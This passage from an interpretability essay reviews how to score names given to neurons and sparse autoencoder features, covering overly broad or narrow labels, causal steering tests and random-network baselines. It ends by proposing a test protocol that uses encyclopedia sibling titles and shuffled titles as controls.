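*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring a name and finds that most favour names that are too broad or too narrow. It gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A test that uses only the pictures that activate the neuron gives "animal" a perfect score, because they all show animals. A test that uses only the pictures that fit the name gives "dog" a perfect score, because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU), the measure that Network Dissection uses, gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

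They turned this into two tests of the scores. The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of the cases where the correct concept is present, as if the name were too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many false labels as there are true ones, as if the name were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which the score fell noticeably, averaged over image and language models.

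| Score | Fell when the name was too narrow | Fell when the name was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that fit the name | 99% | 0% |
| Share of inputs fitting the name that are active | 46% | 100% |
| AUC as *CoSy* uses it | 53% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |

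Correlation over all inputs, IoU, cosine similarity and two other standard measures pass the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. Correlation becomes unreliable when half of the inputs are those that activate the neuron most and half are random, which is how Bills and colleagues and many later studies sampled them. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons with known concepts, and correlation over all inputs was the best at ranking correct names above incorrect ones.

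The trouble comes mainly from features that are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages, and a name fits those 100 and another 100. The name is twice as broad as it should be, and its IoU is 0.5. But its balanced accuracy is still 0.9995, because it fits all the active passages and excludes 99.9 percent of the inactive ones.

Tests with generated examples are prone to the opposite error, accepting a name that is too narrow. A feature for sport in general responds strongly to pictures of football, so *CoSy* would give it a high score under the name Football. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest pairing such a test with one that starts from the inputs that activate the feature.

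### Changing the feature and watching the output

These tests all concern when a feature is active, but some features are easier to describe by what they make a model write. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that leads the model to produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the passages where it is active share no simple property.

For such cases, Paulo and colleagues strengthen the feature while the model writes, then give the result to another language model and measure how probable it finds the feature's description. The score is the average over many prompts of

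log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | unaltered text)

They compare features only at equal strength, which they measure by how far the change shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. Otherwise, an extreme change could make a model repeat the same few words, which would make almost any feature easy to describe.

A causal test still has the problem of overlap. Strengthening a football feature should make a model write about football, but text about football is also about sport, so both names would become more probable. A better test would have the reader choose among Football, Sport, Tennis and Stadium after seeing the altered text.

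Deleting a feature's direction can also affect other features whose directions overlap with it. In the earlier invented example, football and tennis have a cosine of 0.64, so removing football's direction from an activation that represents tennis would remove 41 percent of the activation's squared length (0.64²). The model might then get worse at tennis questions even if the name Football were exactly right. Setting the strength of an autoencoder's football feature to zero, as Shin and Kim did with their industrial safety feature, avoids this problem because nothing changes in passages where the feature was already inactive.

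### High scores from networks that have learned nothing

A feature's name can also be accurate but reveal very little about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, especially for larger models, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred scored near chance.

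This is probably because a random network still passes on information about its input. If the token "football" always enters as the same vector, it produces a recognisable pattern even after several random layers. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and "the word football" correctly labels it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the label scores did not reflect this change.

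Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score doesn't prove that the features come from learning. They don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. Two other studies suggest that the problem may lie partly in autoencoders and the way people score them, and not in every method of finding features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high detection scores for a random GPT-2, but its features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder with a different seed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features without an autoencoder, directly in a model's own dimensions. In random versions of three models, its unsupervised search produced one feature in 600 attempts, and that one made no sense.

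Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The labels still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The researchers also ran a causal test, editing facts such as the country a city is in, and this version scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders.

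This baseline is less random than it seems. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any concept, while unrelated directions in this space typically have cosines of about 0.02. The baseline could therefore still learn much of what an ordinary autoencoder learns. The causal test also selects a set of features to change together, so it provides little evidence about whether any one of them is named correctly.

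A stricter version by Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely and trained only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. It did worse on the causal test, scoring about 0.57 to 0.62, but still well enough to be worrying. The activation route could still find a sensible encyclopedia title for such a feature, because the feature's activity is learned, but the direction route would have only a random vector to use. Disagreement between the two routes would therefore be a warning sign.

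Another check is to test the feature on passages that discuss the subject without naming it. A feature for football as a subject should activate on a match report that mentions penalties, corners and the offside rule but never names the game, while a feature that only tracks the token "football" will not.

### What overlap does to a check

Most label tests use random passages as negatives, meaning examples where the feature should be inactive, so they can barely distinguish between overlapping titles. In an invented example, 50 passages are about football, 50 are about other sports and 50 are about unrelated subjects, and each feature is active on exactly the passages about its subject. The last two columns give the IoU with and without the passages about other sports.

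| Feature | Name tested | Active, fits the name | Active, doesn't fit | Inactive, fits the name | IoU, all 150 | IoU, without other sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Football | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Football | Sport | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Sport | Sport | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sport | Football | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A good measure can't make up for passages missing from the test. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend IoU, among other measures, but it gives all four combinations a perfect score when the test leaves out the passages about other sports.

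Random negatives often leave out the passages that would show a name is too broad. Suppose a feature that responds only to football is named Sport. If one ordinary passage in 100 were about another sport, a set of 50 random negatives would have about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing none. With one such passage in the set, the name Sport would still give the correct prediction for 99 of the 100 passages in a test with 50 positives.

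The remedy is to choose negatives (passages where the feature is inactive) that would fit a mistaken name. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a similar approach, testing labels on random negatives and then on harder ones where another feature with a similar direction is active. The harder negatives depend on which features the autoencoder learned. An encyclopedia's categories can supply negatives in advance, and these would be the same for every model.

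For a feature named Football, the relevant passages would come from several places around that title:

- Sibling titles, such as Tennis and Rugby, supply negatives. If the feature is active on them, the name is too narrow.
- The parent title, Sport, supplies passages about sport in general, such as the history of the Olympic movement. Those that don't concern football are negatives too.
- Child titles, such as Penalty kick, supply positives for Football, because a passage about a penalty kick is about football. They become negatives when one tests a child title as a rival name. If the feature is active on only one of them, Football is too broad.
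- Associated titles, such as Stadium, supply negatives like a report of a concert in a stadium.

To pick the closest siblings as the hardest negatives, a tester could rank a category's siblings by the share of the category's parents they also have, a measure Simhi and Markovitch used to clean up Wikipedia's category links. If a category has four parents, a sibling that shares three of them would rank above a sibling that shares only one.

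Readers would still have to check the passages, because a tennis article may compare tennis with football, and Wikipedia's category links are often loose. A passage about nuclear power would not be a fair negative example for Nuclear energy, because the two titles are near-synonyms. If readers judge that two titles fit almost exactly the same passages, the tester should treat them as one name.

### A protocol with shuffled titles as the control

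The following procedure combines these tests. It is a proposal derived from them, and nobody seems to have run it on encyclopedia titles.

1. Choose a dated copy of the encyclopedia, the category links, the rule for picking a title and the threshold for leaving a feature unnamed. Do this before looking at any results.
2. Divide the texts into two parts that share no documents. Name the features using one part only.
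3. For each feature, collect test passages from the other part. Include passages where it is active at every strength, random passages, and passages on the sibling, parent, child and associated titles. Cut them all to the same length at random points, with no marks.
4. Give readers the title, the opening of its article and the passages, but not the activations. They decide which passages fit the title.
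5. Compare their answers with the feature's activity, using IoU or correlation. Report each group of passages separately as well, because a single figure depends on how many hard negatives the tester included. With 200 passages about other sports in the table above, the IoU of Sport for the football feature would fall from 0.50 to 0.20.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with titles shuffled among all the features, and again with each title replaced by one of its siblings.
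7. Run the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights.
8. Strengthen each feature while the network writes on unrelated prompts, and have readers choose among the title, its siblings and its parent. Do the same with random directions of equal strength.

The two shuffles in step 6 detect different problems. If titles shuffled among all the features score as well as the real ones, the score doesn't depend on the names. If only titles shuffled among siblings score as well, the names identify the right subject area but are unreliable in detail.

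The comparison with siblings is easy to interpret if we count how often a feature's own title scores highest. Suppose readers judge each feature's passages against its own title and four siblings. By chance, the feature's own title would score highest for 10 out of 50 features on average, and for 17 or more only about 1.4 percent of the time.

Several patterns in the results would point to particular faults:

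| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The title does no better than a random one | The name is wrong, or the feature has no subject |
| The title beats random ones but not its siblings | Right area, wrong title |
| The feature is active on many sibling passages | The title is too narrow |
| The feature is silent on some child titles | The title is too broad, or absorption has left gaps |
| The random network does equally well | The feature may only track particular words |
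| The title predicts activity but not the change in output | The name describes the input and not the feature's effect |

Language models could do most of the reading. Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that writing descriptions for a million features would cost about $200, so the judgements should be affordable for at least a few thousand features, even with many passages and several titles for each. People should still judge a sample of the same passages, because a language model may share the network's odd associations with a title and so confirm a name that misleads human readers. The sample needs more than 20 passages per collection for an agreement of 65 percent to be meaningful.
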